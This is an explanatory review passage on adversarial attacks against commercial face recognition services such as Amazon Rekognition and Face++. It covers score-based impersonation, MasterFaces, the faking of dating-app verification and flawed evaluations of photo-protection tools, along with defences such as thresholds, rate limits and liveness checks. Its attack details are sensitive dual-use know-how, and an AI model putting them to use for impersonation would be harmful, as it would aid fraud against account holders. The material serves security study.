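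The 2025 study gives a simple estimate of how many scores an attacker needs to reach a match threshold. If the embeddings have d dimensions and the attacker learns the target's position along k of them, the squared cosine between the target and the attacker's best reconstruction is k/d on average, so the cosine is roughly √(k/d). With d = 512 and k = 100, the cosine is 0.44, well above a threshold of 0.34. Reaching a threshold τ requires k to be at least dτ². With d = 512, that is 60 scores for a threshold of 0.34 and about 150 for 0.54. Amazon does not disclose the dimension of its embeddings, so these numbers are only illustrative.

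Kim and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's CompareFaces to compare each target photograph with 100 generated faces. They fixed the faces in advance, so the queries were non-adaptive, meaning that none depended on an earlier answer. From the scores, they generated a new face intended to match the target on the service while appearing to be of a different gender or race. An attempt counted as a success only if the service matched the new face to the target and an attribute classifier gave it the intended label.

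At Amazon's default threshold of 80 out of 100, up to 93.9% of attempts succeeded with targets from FairFace and up to 91.5% with targets from LFW. At 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the rates fell to at most 13.7% and 6.0%. The paper's introduction gives the 13.7% figure, but a further test on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, produced some higher rates. Faces generated to look white matched their targets in 98.2% of attempts at 80 and 41.0% at 99. The lowest rates, for faces generated to look female, were 92.0% and 8.6%.

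Querying Amazon made a large difference. When the group developed attacks using only their own network and then transferred them to Amazon, success on CelebA-HQ was between 22.2% and 62.8% at a threshold of 80 and at most 6.6% at 99. Using a generator that produced sharper, more realistic faces did not help either, with success of at most 3.3% at 99 on LFW and FairFace.

### The threshold of 99, 2026

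Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) targeted strict thresholds in *Breaking High Confidence*. They first investigated why their earlier attack, which used 100 scores, failed at those thresholds. On an open network, they estimated that a false match rate of one in a million corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.52. Faces from the earlier attack averaged 0.33, and only about 0.2% passed.

They found three sources of error. The attacker's own network arranges faces slightly differently from the target's, the 100 comparison faces do not capture the whole embedding, and the generator does not reproduce the intended embedding exactly. When they artificially removed the first and third errors, the average cosine rose to 0.53. When they also chose comparison faces that cover the directions in which real faces vary most, it rose to 0.64, and more than 97% of the faces passed. This is why 100 scores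 can be enough at a threshold where the estimate for random directions is about 150.

An attacker cannot remove these errors completely, but the group reduced all three and tested the improved method on CompareFaces in March 2026. The service was running version 7 of its face model, which Amazon had announced in December 2023. The targets were the first photograph of each same-person pair in three standard collections: LFW, CFP-FP (which includes side-on faces) and AgeDB (which pairs photographs of people at different ages). The table shows the share of generated faces that matched their target.

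| Attack and targets | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, re-run on LFW | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| New attack, LFW | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| New attack, CFP-FP | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.2% |
| New attack, AgeDB | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

The earlier attack originally scored 27.0% and 13.9% on LFW at thresholds of 80 and 90. The group suspect Amazon's change from version 6 to 7 explains the lower figures in the new run, though differences in their re-implementation could also have contributed.

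The budget of 100 covers only comparisons with the target. The method also needs scores for all 4,950 pairs of the 100 generated faces, but the attacker can collect these once on their own account and reuse them for every target.

The generated faces, at 128 by 128 pixels, look unlike their targets, so an employee who compared the pictures by eye would probably notice the difference. Some still scored higher than a second real photograph of the target.

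The larger obstacle for an attacker is obtaining the scores. CompareFaces returns them to Amazon's customer, such as a bank, but the bank's login page can show the user only "accepted" or "rejected". Kim and colleagues (2026) consider hiding the scores a straightforward defence, except against insiders such as developers who can read the service's raw responses. The 92.8% is the risk from someone who can see 100 scores against the target's enrolled photograph. An ordinary user who sees only whether the login was accepted cannot carry out this attack.

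### MasterFaces and repeated login attempts, 2026

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied an impostor who knows nothing about the target's face and gets only a few login attempts but, like any ordinary user, can buy access to the same cloud service that the login system uses. A MasterFace is a generated face whose embedding lies where many people's embeddings are clustered, so it falsely matches more people than a typical face does.

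The group bought comparisons, at a one-off cost of about $100, and used them to work out how Amazon's network arranges photographs of 93,431 people. They then generated sets of 5, 10 or 30 faces that together came close to as many people as possible. The baseline was an impostor who submits the same number of randomly chosen photographs. The table gives the share of LFW faces that at least one attempt matched, at three thresholds defined by false match rate (FMR).

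| Attempts | Impostor | FMR 1 in 1,000 | FMR 1 in 10,000 | FMR 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unprepared | 0.49% | 0.049% | 0.007% |
| | MasterFaces | 1.37% | 0.143% | 0.046% |
| 10 | Unprepared | 0.98% | 0.098% | 0.014% |
| | MasterFaces | 2.22% | 0.199% | 0.059% |
| 30 | Unprepared | 2.92% | 0.294% | 0.041% |
| | MasterFaces | 5.22% | 0.817% | 0.114% |

MasterFaces increased the impostor's chances on Amazon by a factor of 1.75 to 6.57 across LFW and a second set of 10,572 faces from CASIA-WebFace. The paper's headline factor of 9.5 comes from an open network. Both the lowest and highest Amazon factors come from tests with five attempts at the strictest threshold. The factors at that threshold are imprecise because they are based on very few successes. On CASIA-WebFace, the 0.014% success rate with five attempts amounts to one or two faces.

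The purchased comparisons were essential. MasterFaces computed without them, using only the group's own network, matched 0.43% of LFW faces on Amazon, slightly fewer than random photographs did. This test allowed five attempts and used a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

Even a tripled risk is small for any one account. It matters more when an attacker needs to match only one of many people, either because any account will do or because a door system searches a gallery of everyone with access. If a set of attempts matches a random person with probability ρ, it matches at least one of N enrolled people with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, assuming independence. For five attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the CASIA-WebFace results put ρ at 0.055% for an unprepared impostor and 0.158% for MasterFaces. In an office with 500 enrolled people, the chance of opening the door would be about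 24% for the unprepared impostor and 55% with MasterFaces.

### What a stricter threshold changes

Raising the threshold reduced impersonation in all three Hanyang studies, by very different amounts. When the threshold rose from 80 to 99, the best success rate of the 2025 attack on FairFace fell from 93.9% to 13.7%, while that of the 2026 attack on LFW fell only from 99.9% to 92.8%. For MasterFaces with ten attempts, moving to a threshold with one-hundredth the false match rate cut success on LFW from 2.2% to 0.06%. A strict threshold therefore defends well against impostors who know little about the target but poorly against an attacker with 100 accurate scores.

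Raising the match threshold also helps anyone who wants to avoid a match, because a weaker perturbation is then enough. Hussain and colleagues found that Amazon missed about 70% of altered same-person pairs at a threshold that was apparently only 50. At 80 or 99, it would have missed at least as many. Genuine customers with poor photographs are also more likely to be rejected at a higher threshold. According to Kim and colleagues (2025), raising the threshold of an already trained network increases false rejections so much that the approach is unsuitable for practical use.

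Training a network for a strict threshold from the start may work better. The 2025 group built a prototype this way and reported that it reduced the success of their attack by more than 80% compared with two open networks. The 2026 group tested their stronger attack on a network with the 2025 paper's defence. At a false match rate of one in a million, 0.13% of the generated faces matched, compared with 85% and 89% on two ordinary networks of the same architecture. However, the attacker used the same surrogate in every case. A surrogate more like the defended network might succeed more often, and only Amazon can retrain Rekognition to check whether the defence works there.

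### Rate limits, query monitoring and liveness checks

The vendors' rate limits hinder only attacks that need many thousands of queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues used about 10,000 queries to design a printed forehead patch that prevents an open network from recognizing the wearer. Sending that many to Azure's free tier would take more than eight hours. By contrast, 100 comparisons take four seconds on Rekognition, even at the lowest limit listed for its image functions.

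A limit on attempts against one account is more useful, but the bank or app that runs the login page has to set it. When Kim and colleagues (2026) restricted older score-based attacks to 100 queries, success reached only about 1%, even at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Their own attack approached 100% success after 60 queries at thresholds of 80 and 90. At a threshold of 99, it rarely worked with fewer than about 50 queries, so a much lower limit would protect accounts using that threshold. For MasterFaces, reducing the limit from 30 attempts to five cut success on LFW from 0.82% to 0.14% at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A limit of three would not have stopped RAF, because its main test already assumed only three attempts.

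Query monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in what a customer sends. An attack that improves one image step by step produces a long series of similar pictures, and both Kim et al. papers cite research on detecting such series. Their 100 comparison faces are fixed in advance and do not form such a series. A vendor could instead check whether a customer submits the same set of unusual faces for comparison with one person after another. None of these studies tested any form of monitoring on a commercial service.

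Vendors could also make the scores less informative. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020), by two of the three researchers behind RAF, proposes returning a score of 100% whenever a submitted face looks synthetic, to misdirect the attacker's search. The 2025 group and Paik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to all scores, but neither tested it. To stop MasterFaces, the vendor would have to add the noise, because that attacker buys the scores separately and needs none from the login page.

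Tariq and colleagues evaluated a filter that rejects deepfakes before they reach the recognition service. The best version combined three detectors and was 98.2% accurate. They report that this filter would reduce the share of deepfakes taken for the intended celebrity from 28.0% to 0.5% on Amazon and from 33.1% to 0.6% on Microsoft. These figures equal the original rates multiplied by the filter's 1.8% error rate, so the group probably calculated them without retesting the services on the remaining images. The calculation assumes that deepfakes that get past the filter are no better than others at fooling the service. The filter was also trained on the same five kinds of deepfake, and a new kind might get past it more easily.

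A liveness check tries to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. It could block many of these attacks. The Hanyang groups sent image files directly to Amazon, but an impostor at a login page may have to show the generated face to a camera, and printing or displaying the face could distort it enough to lower its match score. Both 2026 papers leave this for future work.

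The 2025 group came closest to testing a live check, on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They generated profile pictures from their own selfies, uploaded them and completed the apps' real-time face verification in person. They report that all three apps awarded verification badges, although the people in the pictures looked different from the people who took the test, in some cases differing in gender. Bumble and Badoo are publicly known to use Rekognition, while Tinder's supplier is unconfirmed. The group does not report how many profiles it tried. A liveness check cannot prevent this deception, because the person in front of the camera is real and only the reference picture is fake.

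## The 2026 re-measurement on Face++ and Rekognition

Developers of photo-protection tools usually measure success on public recognition networks, and some report that more than 90% of altered photographs escape a match. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, a preprint from Sabanci University in Istanbul, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) argue that such figures are a poor guide to how the tools perform against deployed systems, because the usual laboratory test gives the network the wrong picture and judges the result by the wrong threshold. They rescored existing altered photographs under more realistic conditions, without changing the files, and sent about 100 of them to Face++ and Amazon Rekognition.

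### What the laboratory tests fed the network

A deployed system detects a face, aligns it and crops it before recognition. The group examined the released code or papers for thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026. Seven shrink the whole photograph to the network's input size. Four crop to the detector's box without aligning the face, and one has no documentation of this step. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, aligned faces when measuring success. LowKey, which includes alignment in its optimisation, is not among the thirteen because its developers released no source code.

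To measure the difference, the group altered 1,000 portraits from the FFHQ collection to prevent recognition. They optimised each perturbation on three public networks, tested it on a fourth, and averaged the results over all four combinations. An attack succeeded if the similarity between the altered photograph and its original fell below the match threshold. Whole photographs and aligned crops had separate thresholds, each set for a false match rate of 1%.

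| Attack | Success on whole photographs | Success on aligned crops |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Allocation attack | 92.9% | 86.0% |

MI-FGSM, a standard transfer attack from 2018, could change every pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255 in this test. The allocation attack, from the group's own earlier work, uses a network to decide how much each pixel may change, up to about 26 levels, and concentrates the changes on the face.

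MI-FGSM lost 56% of its measured success and the allocation attack lost 7%, but these losses varied with the test setup. MI-FGSM lost 36% when the group prepared the surrogates' input differently and regenerated the images. Both attacks lost much more on three newer networks that had not served as surrogates, where MI-FGSM's success fell from 40.9% to 1.9% and the allocation attack's from 75.5% to 35.1%.

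The group's own alignment code does not explain these losses. The group also tested the three newer networks with the detector, alignment and preprocessing of InsightFace, a public face recognition library, and a transfer attack optimised on whole photographs still lost 38 to 55 percentage points.

### Why the same file protects less

Cropping removes about 39% of the photograph, including part of the perturbation, which might make the perturbation ineffective. The group tested this on 300 portraits by adding the steps of a deployed system one at a time. The table shows how each step changed the success rate, in percentage points.

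| Step added | MI-FGSM | Allocation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmarks found on the altered photograph | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Resampling, which computes the pixels of the small image from those of the large one, clearly caused most of the damage, though the size of each contribution may depend on the order of the steps. The laboratory test shrinks the photograph's full 256-pixel width to 112 pixels. Alignment shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to the same 112, so the face reaches the network about 1.28 times as large as in the laboratory test. Alignment also computes the new pixels from different positions in the original.

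To separate the effect of position from that of scale, the group moved the sampling positions by half a pixel of the small image, or 1.14 pixels of the original, while keeping the picture's size and content the same. The table shows the success of MI-FGSM before and after the shift.

| Network tested | Original positions | Shifted by half a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 10.5% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 5.5% |
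| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 3.0% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 36.5% |

The allocation attack lost at most 3.5 points on any network.

As a simplified example of how such a small shift can matter, suppose the perturbation alternates between +1 and −1 along a row of pixels. A program that shrinks the row by keeping every second pixel gets only +1s. If it starts one pixel later, which is half a pixel in the smaller row, it gets only −1s, which reverses the perturbation. The shift barely changes a smoother perturbation, with long runs of +1 followed by long runs of −1.

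MI-FGSM's perturbations consist largely of fine detail, while the allocation attack's are mostly smooth. To test whether this explains the difference, the group computed MI-FGSM's perturbation at 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarged it. The loss from the half-pixel shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2, but success on whole photographs also fell, from 59.3% to 42.9%. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) had earlier recommended smoother perturbations because JPEG compression mainly removes fine detail.

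Smooth perturbations are still sensitive to scale. On IR152, the allocation attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the face in the aligned crop was at the scale used in the optimisation. Its success rate fell to 71.0% when the scale differed by a factor of 1.28 and to 52.3% at a factor of 1.47. MI-FGSM lost most of its success even at the matching scale, because the sampling positions had changed.

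FaceNet stands out in the half-pixel test because it takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while the other three networks take 112 by 112. A whole-photograph test on one of those three therefore samples the picture at exactly the positions used in the optimisation. When the group made FaceNet use the 112-pixel grid too, MI-FGSM's loss from alignment on that network rose from 9.5 points to 28.5. Some of the apparent transfer between networks therefore came only from their shrinking the picture in the same way.

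The usual test can also underrate a method, and ranking the tools by it would have placed TIP-IM too low. TIP-IM computes its perturbation on the aligned face and then fits it back into the photograph, much as Zhong and Deng did for TALFW. It succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned crops.

### Thresholds copied since 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four match thresholds, one for each public network, which were supposed to give a false match rate of 1%. The group traced them to July 2021 code for a tool called Adv-Makeup and found the same values, to six decimal places, in the code of seven later methods. None of the papers explains how the thresholds were calculated.

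A threshold that works for aligned crops can be wrong for whole photographs. Portraits of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, so the network gives them higher similarity scores when given whole photographs than when given crops. The group measured this effect on all 124,750 pairs of 500 unaltered portraits.

| Network | Copied threshold | False match rate, aligned | False match rate, whole | Threshold for 1%, whole |
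|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 1.41% | 2.32% | 0.202 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 1.82% | 3.67% | 0.311 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.483 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.79% | 5.36% | 0.402 |

FFHQ doesn't record who is in each portrait, so the group repeated the check with 500 named people from CelebA-HQ. The false match rates were 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops. The difference was clear for every network except FaceNet.

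A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier. Suppose an altered photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to its original on MobileFace. With the copied threshold of 0.302, it counts as a match and the dodge fails. With the correct threshold of 0.402, the dodge succeeds. If 0.35 is instead the similarity to someone the attacker wants to impersonate, the attack counts as a success with the copied threshold and a failure with the correct one.

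The group re-ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, two tools that add makeup to a face image so that face recognition matches it to a chosen person. With corrected thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate on whole photographs fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, and DiffAM's fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. The DiffAM figures cannot correct its published result of 75.8%, because the group never reproduced that result and could explain only a small part of the gap.

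With correct thresholds, the group's evidence that whole-photograph tests exaggerate success by skipping alignment applies only to dodging, not to impersonation. For dodging with MI-FGSM, the drop in success caused by alignment grew from 19.3 points to 30.5. For impersonation, AMT-GAN's drop shrank from 12.8 points to 1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, and DiffAM did 8.1 points better on aligned crops.

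### A comparison that needs no threshold

A success rate can stay the same even when similarity changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and alignment raises the similarity between an altered photograph and its original from 0.10 to 0.25. The dodge succeeds without alignment and fails with it, so the success rate falls. If alignment raises another photograph's similarity from 0.50 to 0.65, the dodge fails both times and the success rate does not change, although the perturbation has lost just as much of its effect.

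Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also report what they call the paired cosine shift. Let c be the cosine similarity between an altered photograph and its original, and τ the match threshold. The margin τ − c is positive when the dodge succeeds. Using the subscript w for whole photographs and a for aligned crops, alignment changes the margin by

(τₐ − cₐ) − (τ_w − c_w) = (τₐ − τ_w) − (cₐ − c_w).

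An unaltered photograph is identical to its original, so its similarity is 1 in both cases and its margin changes by τₐ − τ_w. This part comes only from the choice of thresholds. Subtracting it leaves

Δcos = c_w − cₐ.

A negative value means that the altered face resembles the original more after alignment, so the whole-photograph test overstated the protection. The value is the difference between two similarity scores and does not depend on any threshold, so doubts about the group's thresholds do not explain the shift.

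The group compared the two measures by varying how much MI-FGSM could change each pixel value.

| Limit per pixel value | Success on whole photographs | Change after alignment | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 16 levels | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 32 levels | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

With a limit of 8 levels, the attack almost never succeeded even before alignment, so alignment could reduce its success only slightly. With a limit of 32, most photographs stayed below the threshold even after alignment. The cosine shift stayed nearly the same throughout.

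In the main set of 1,000 portraits, MI-FGSM produced an average shift of −0.109 on the four older networks and −0.239 on the three newer ones. The allocation attack averaged −0.013 and −0.142 respectively, and the group describes the shift on the newer networks as 10.7 times as large. This ratio is misleading because a shift of +0.136 on MobileFace, one of the older networks, partly cancels the negative shifts on the other three. Without MobileFace, the older average is −0.063 and the ratio is about 2.3.

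A cosine shift doesn't measure how many people a system would fail to recognise. An outsider also can't calculate the shift for a commercial service, because that requires running the same network on whole and aligned photographs. Face++ and Rekognition do their own preprocessing and return scores on their own scales, so the group had to use success rates for them.

### Results on the two services

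The group sent 99 portraits to Face++ and 100 to Rekognition. The table compares the services with IR152, a public network that was not used as a surrogate for these images. In the rows marked "with alignment", the attack accounted for alignment when computing the perturbation.

| Attack | IR152, whole | IR152, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition, threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
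| MI-FGSM with alignment | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Allocation attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| Allocation attack with alignment | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

The whole-photograph test overstated success on both services in every row. It gave a success rate of 72.0% for MI-FGSM, compared with 13.1% on Face++ and 8.0% on Rekognition. It gave 100.0% for the allocation attack, compared with 18.0% on Rekognition.

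Tests on aligned crops predicted the Face++ results much better than tests on whole photographs, with an average error over the four rows of 7.2 points compared with 31.7. The close match for MI-FGSM (13.0% and 13.1%) is partly luck, because Face++ uses a different network and, with only 99 portraits, the true Face++ rate could plausibly be from 7% to 20%.

On Rekognition, alignment accounts for less of the gap. The average error was 48.2 points for whole photographs and 23.8 for aligned crops. Aligning the faces reduced the allocation attack's success on IR152 from 100% to 72%, but its success on Rekognition was another 54 points lower. The remaining difference must have another cause, such as Amazon's network or match threshold.

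For Face++, the group chose a threshold that gave a false match rate of 1% on 300 pairs of different people, and used the same pairs to check the rate that Face++ documents. They could not identify a 1% threshold for Rekognition, because none of the 300 pairs scored above 10 out of 100 and every threshold from 10 to 90 gave no false matches. That result is still compatible with a true false match rate of up to about 1.2%.

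The group used Amazon's documented threshold of 80 for its main comparison, but also reported others.

| Attack | Threshold 10 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| MI-FGSM with alignment | 9% | 38% | 54% | 65% |
| Allocation attack | 7% | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| Allocation attack with alignment | 21% | 53% | 74% | 78% |

The ordinary versions did poorly at every threshold in the table, so the large gap between laboratory and service results does not depend on using a threshold of 80. The group did not report results at 99, where dodging would have succeeded at least as often as at 90.

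These low rates don't show that Rekognition has become robust to perturbed faces. ReFace had stopped Amazon from matching about 70% of altered same-person pairs with changes of only about 8 levels. However, its developers used cropped faces, ten surrogates and a different photograph of the person for comparison. Parlayıcı and colleagues used three surrogates and tested dodging by comparing each altered photograph with its original, which makes dodging harder, as in Face-Off's Matt Damon test.

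### Taking alignment into account

The improved versions randomly choose about half of the optimisation steps in which to adjust the full photograph according to its effect on the aligned face, as LowKey does. They use the whole photograph in the other steps. On Face++, this raised MI-FGSM's success by 43.4 points and the allocation attack's by 27.3. On Rekognition, at a threshold of 80, the gains were 45.5 and 56.0 points respectively. A service can therefore resist perturbations designed for whole photographs and still be vulnerable to ones designed for its usual preprocessing.

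Alignment may not account for all of these gains. The software also moves the landmarks slightly at random and switches between the aligned crop and the whole photograph. This variation can improve transfer by keeping the perturbation from depending on one exact version of the picture. In the laboratory, random scaling without alignment produced about half of the allocation attack's 12.2-point gain.

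Other researchers need to confirm the commercial results, which come from a preprint that used about 100 portraits and one set of surrogate models. Parlayıcı and colleagues do not say when they queried the services or which model versions they reached. The allocation attack was also still under review elsewhere. The gap for MI-FGSM does not depend on that attack, since other researchers developed MI-FGSM.

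Real systems usually compare a new picture with other photographs of the person, not with the unaltered original. The group tested this kind of comparison only in the laboratory, with 142 people and one to nine other photographs of each. An attack counted as successful only if the altered picture matched none of that person's other photographs. Alignment still reduced MI-FGSM's success by 27.5 points.

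### The choice of detector

A perturbation computed for one crop of a face may also fail on another. Croft, Du and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), using seven public face detectors and 3,000 celebrity photographs. They kept the recognition network the same throughout, so that no perturbation could fail because the network had changed. They tested LowKey, TIP-IM and a momentum attack from the same family as MI-FGSM, but did not run them against any commercial service.

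When the attack and the recognition system used the same detector, nearly every attack succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%. LowKey images made with the MTCNN detector still succeeded 99% of the time when the system used RetinaFace, which crops faces similarly, but only 66% of the time when it used OpenCV's detector. The method used to shrink the crop had little effect on the success rate.

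The experiment also shows why similarity scores from different systems are hard to compare. The same LowKey images had an average similarity to their originals of 0.56 with the Dlib detector and 0.39 with OpenCV's. Yet 96% of the attacks succeeded against Dlib and only 66% against OpenCV, probably because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each system, at a false match rate of 5%.

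A perturbation can shift the face crop it depends on. When the group reran MTCNN on the altered photographs, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%. This small shift weakened the LowKey attack, raising the average similarity of its images to their originals from −0.58 to −0.30. In the Istanbul experiments, finding the landmarks on the altered photograph made the attacks slightly stronger. The Istanbul group attributes the difference to the optimisation, because a perturbation computed for one exact crop weakens when the crop moves, while one computed for the whole photograph does not depend on the crop, and a badly aligned face is harder to recognise.

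Croft and colleagues left alignment out of their study, which may have made the choice of detector look more important than it is in a complete system. Alignment should remove much of the difference between the detectors' crops. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that switching from MTCNN to RetinaFace changed success on aligned crops by less than two points. But these two detectors already agreed closely without alignment, so this was an easy test of whether alignment removes the difference.

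Cropping to the detector's box without aligning the face is also a poor approximation of a deployed system. On one of the newer networks, an attack succeeded on 74.7% of whole photographs, 20.0% of aligned crops and 10.0% of unaligned crops. Four of the thirteen methods in the Istanbul survey were tested on unaligned crops.

### Average confidence scores from Face++ and Aliyun

Two other tools from 2026 were tested on commercial services, but their developers reported confidence scores instead of success rates. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits a portrait according to a written request, such as adding glasses or lipstick, while making it resemble a chosen other person to recognition software. *SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) changes the person's appearance to human viewers but is meant to keep the original person recognisable to software. Someone with the right password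 can recover the original photograph.

Both groups used Face++ and Aliyun, the cloud service of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Flux-Guard results are average scores between the edited portraits and their targets, without a match threshold. Readers can't tell from an average how many portraits would match. With a threshold of 80, for example, an average of 75 could mean that every portrait scored 75 and none passed, or that half scored 95 and passed while the rest scored 55 and failed.

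The Rekognition results show the same problem in real data. MI-FGSM with alignment left an average similarity of 63.0 out of 100, but the share of portraits that escaped a match rose from 38% at a threshold of 50 to 65% at 90. Averages from Face++ and Aliyun can also be compared only if a given score means the same thing on both services.

Bao and colleagues report that SIDeR's scores on 100 images were close to or above those of Adv-CPG, the best competing tool. This comparison probably mixes two tasks, keeping a match with the original person and, for most of the competing tools, creating a match with a stranger. In their laboratory table, unaltered photographs "succeed" only 5.4% of the time on average. That makes sense if success means matching a stranger, but an unaltered photograph would nearly always match the person it shows. Similar scores therefore do not mean the tools are equally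 effective.

The laboratory results for both tools use the four copied thresholds, at which about 1% of strangers should match. In the Flux-Guard tests on CelebA-HQ, however, unaltered photographs matched the targets 10.4% of the time on average, and 23.1% of the time on MobileFace. There were only four targets, and some may resemble many people, but a false match rate well above 1% could also explain these results. Flux-Guard's average success rate of 86.5% therefore includes some matches that needed no attack.

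The two papers also report different results for an older tool, AMT-GAN. Its average success rate on CelebA-HQ is 44.8% in the Flux-Guard paper and 29.5% in the SIDeR paper, although both list the same networks and thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues found the same two sets of figures in earlier papers, neither of which documents the choice that produced the difference. The 15-point gap is larger than Flux-Guard's lead of about 8 points over the best competing tool in its own comparison.

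## Whether and why identification is more fragile than detection

In 2017, Google's detector failed to find the face in an average portrait only after noise had damaged more than half the pixels. ReFace stopped Amazon and Azure from matching most faces by changing each pixel value by at most about 8 levels out of 255. Together, these results make identification look far more fragile than detection.

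The impression that identification is more fragile than detection combines two claims. The first is that a service as a whole stops naming people before it stops finding their faces, which is largely because it has to detect a face before it can identify it. The second is that the recognition network fails under smaller image changes than the detector does. This second claim needs evidence, and results from three Chinese services suggest the opposite for most ordinary corruptions.

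### What follows from the order of the steps

A service can identify a face only if its detector has found it, so however an image is perturbed, the service cannot identify more faces than it detects. The share of faces it identifies is the share it detects multiplied by the share of those that it matches to the right person. For example, if it detects 98% of the faces in a set of altered photographs and matches 20% of those to the right person, it identifies 0.98 × 0.20 = 19.6% of all the faces.

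This shows which success rate is lower, but not always which one falls by a larger proportion. Suppose the same service finds 99% of the faces in unaltered photographs and matches 95% of those, so that it identifies 94%. With the alteration, it loses 1% of its detections and 79% of its identifications. Identification loses at least as large a proportion as detection unless m rises, which can happen if the alteration hides the difficult faces first. For example, a service might find all of 100 clean faces and match 50. Under heavy noise it finds only 60, but these are the clearest ones and it matches 48. It has lost 40% of its detections but only 4% of its identifications.

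Face-Off prevented matches although its developers deliberately left detection working, so an attack on recognition does not have to fool the detector first. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) claims that it does, as part of its case for studying detectors. A person can avoid recognition by defeating either detection or matching, but to impersonate someone else they need detection to work, because a service that finds no face has nothing to compare.

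### One face, many candidate boxes

Detectors are usually argued to be robust because they are redundant. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (Bose and Aarabi, 2018) describes this redundancy in Faster R-CNN, a common detector design. One part of the network proposes boxes of many sizes and positions, typically thousands per image, and another scores each box as face or background. The software then drops boxes that score below a detection threshold and merges those that overlap. Searching at several scales predates neural detectors. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019) traces it to the Viola–Jones method, which first solved face detection in practice.

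The detector misses a face only if every box around it scores below the threshold. If a disturbance had an 80% chance of pushing each of ten overlapping boxes below the threshold, and the boxes failed independently, the detector would miss the face about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Real boxes share most of their pixels and are scored by the same network, so they tend to fail together, and the true figure would be between 11% and 80%. Having several boxes helps most against damage to one part of the face, and least against a perturbation computed to lower all the scores at once.

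A match between two photographs lacks the redundancy that detection has. It depends on one vector from each photograph, u and v, and on whether cos(u, v) ≥ τ, where τ is the match threshold. A gallery with several photographs of the same person restores some redundancy, since the probe needs to match only one of them.

Identification also requires finer distinctions than detection. A detector has to tell faces from everything else, and the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth survives a good deal of blur. A recognition network has to tell apart millions of people who all share that arrangement, so it depends on smaller differences. If this is right, blur should damage matching before detection, while a disturbance that breaks up the overall pattern of the face could damage detection as much as matching.

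### How far an embedding has to turn

Two photographs of the same person might have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46°. If the match threshold is 0.3, or about 73°, the service stops matching them once a perturbation turns one embedding about 27° directly away from the other.

The effect of a turn depends on its direction. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the other embedding, so a random turn by an angle θ changes the similarity to roughly 0.7 × cos θ. The similarity is still 0.62 after 27° and takes about 65° to reach 0.3. An attacker who knows the worst direction needs less than half that turn. This advantage adds to the one that coordinated pixel changes have over random ones.

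Hussain and colleagues illustrate ReFace's ideal outcome as a 180° turn that moves a person's altered photographs to the opposite side of the sphere from their clean ones. In the laboratory, ReFace moved photographs much further than was needed to cross a match threshold. One measure was the probability that a same-person pair scores higher than a different-person pair, which is 50% for guessing. On the network that ReFace had trained against, the perturbations cut this probability from 99% to 3%, so two photographs of one person almost always scored as less similar than photographs of two strangers.

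None of this shows that a detector is harder to fool. A detector also compares two numbers, its highest box score and the detection threshold. The 27° margin would be informative only if we also knew how many brightness levels it takes to produce a turn that large, and how many it takes to push every box score below the threshold. Both numbers depend on the particular networks.

### What a larger gallery costs

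Identification is harder than verification because every person in the gallery is another chance for a false match. With N strangers in the gallery and a false match rate of f, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N if the comparisons are independent.

A vendor who will accept one false alarm in 100 searches needs a false match rate per comparison of 1 in 100 when the gallery holds one person, about 1 in 50,000 when it holds 500, and about 1 in a million when it holds 10,000.

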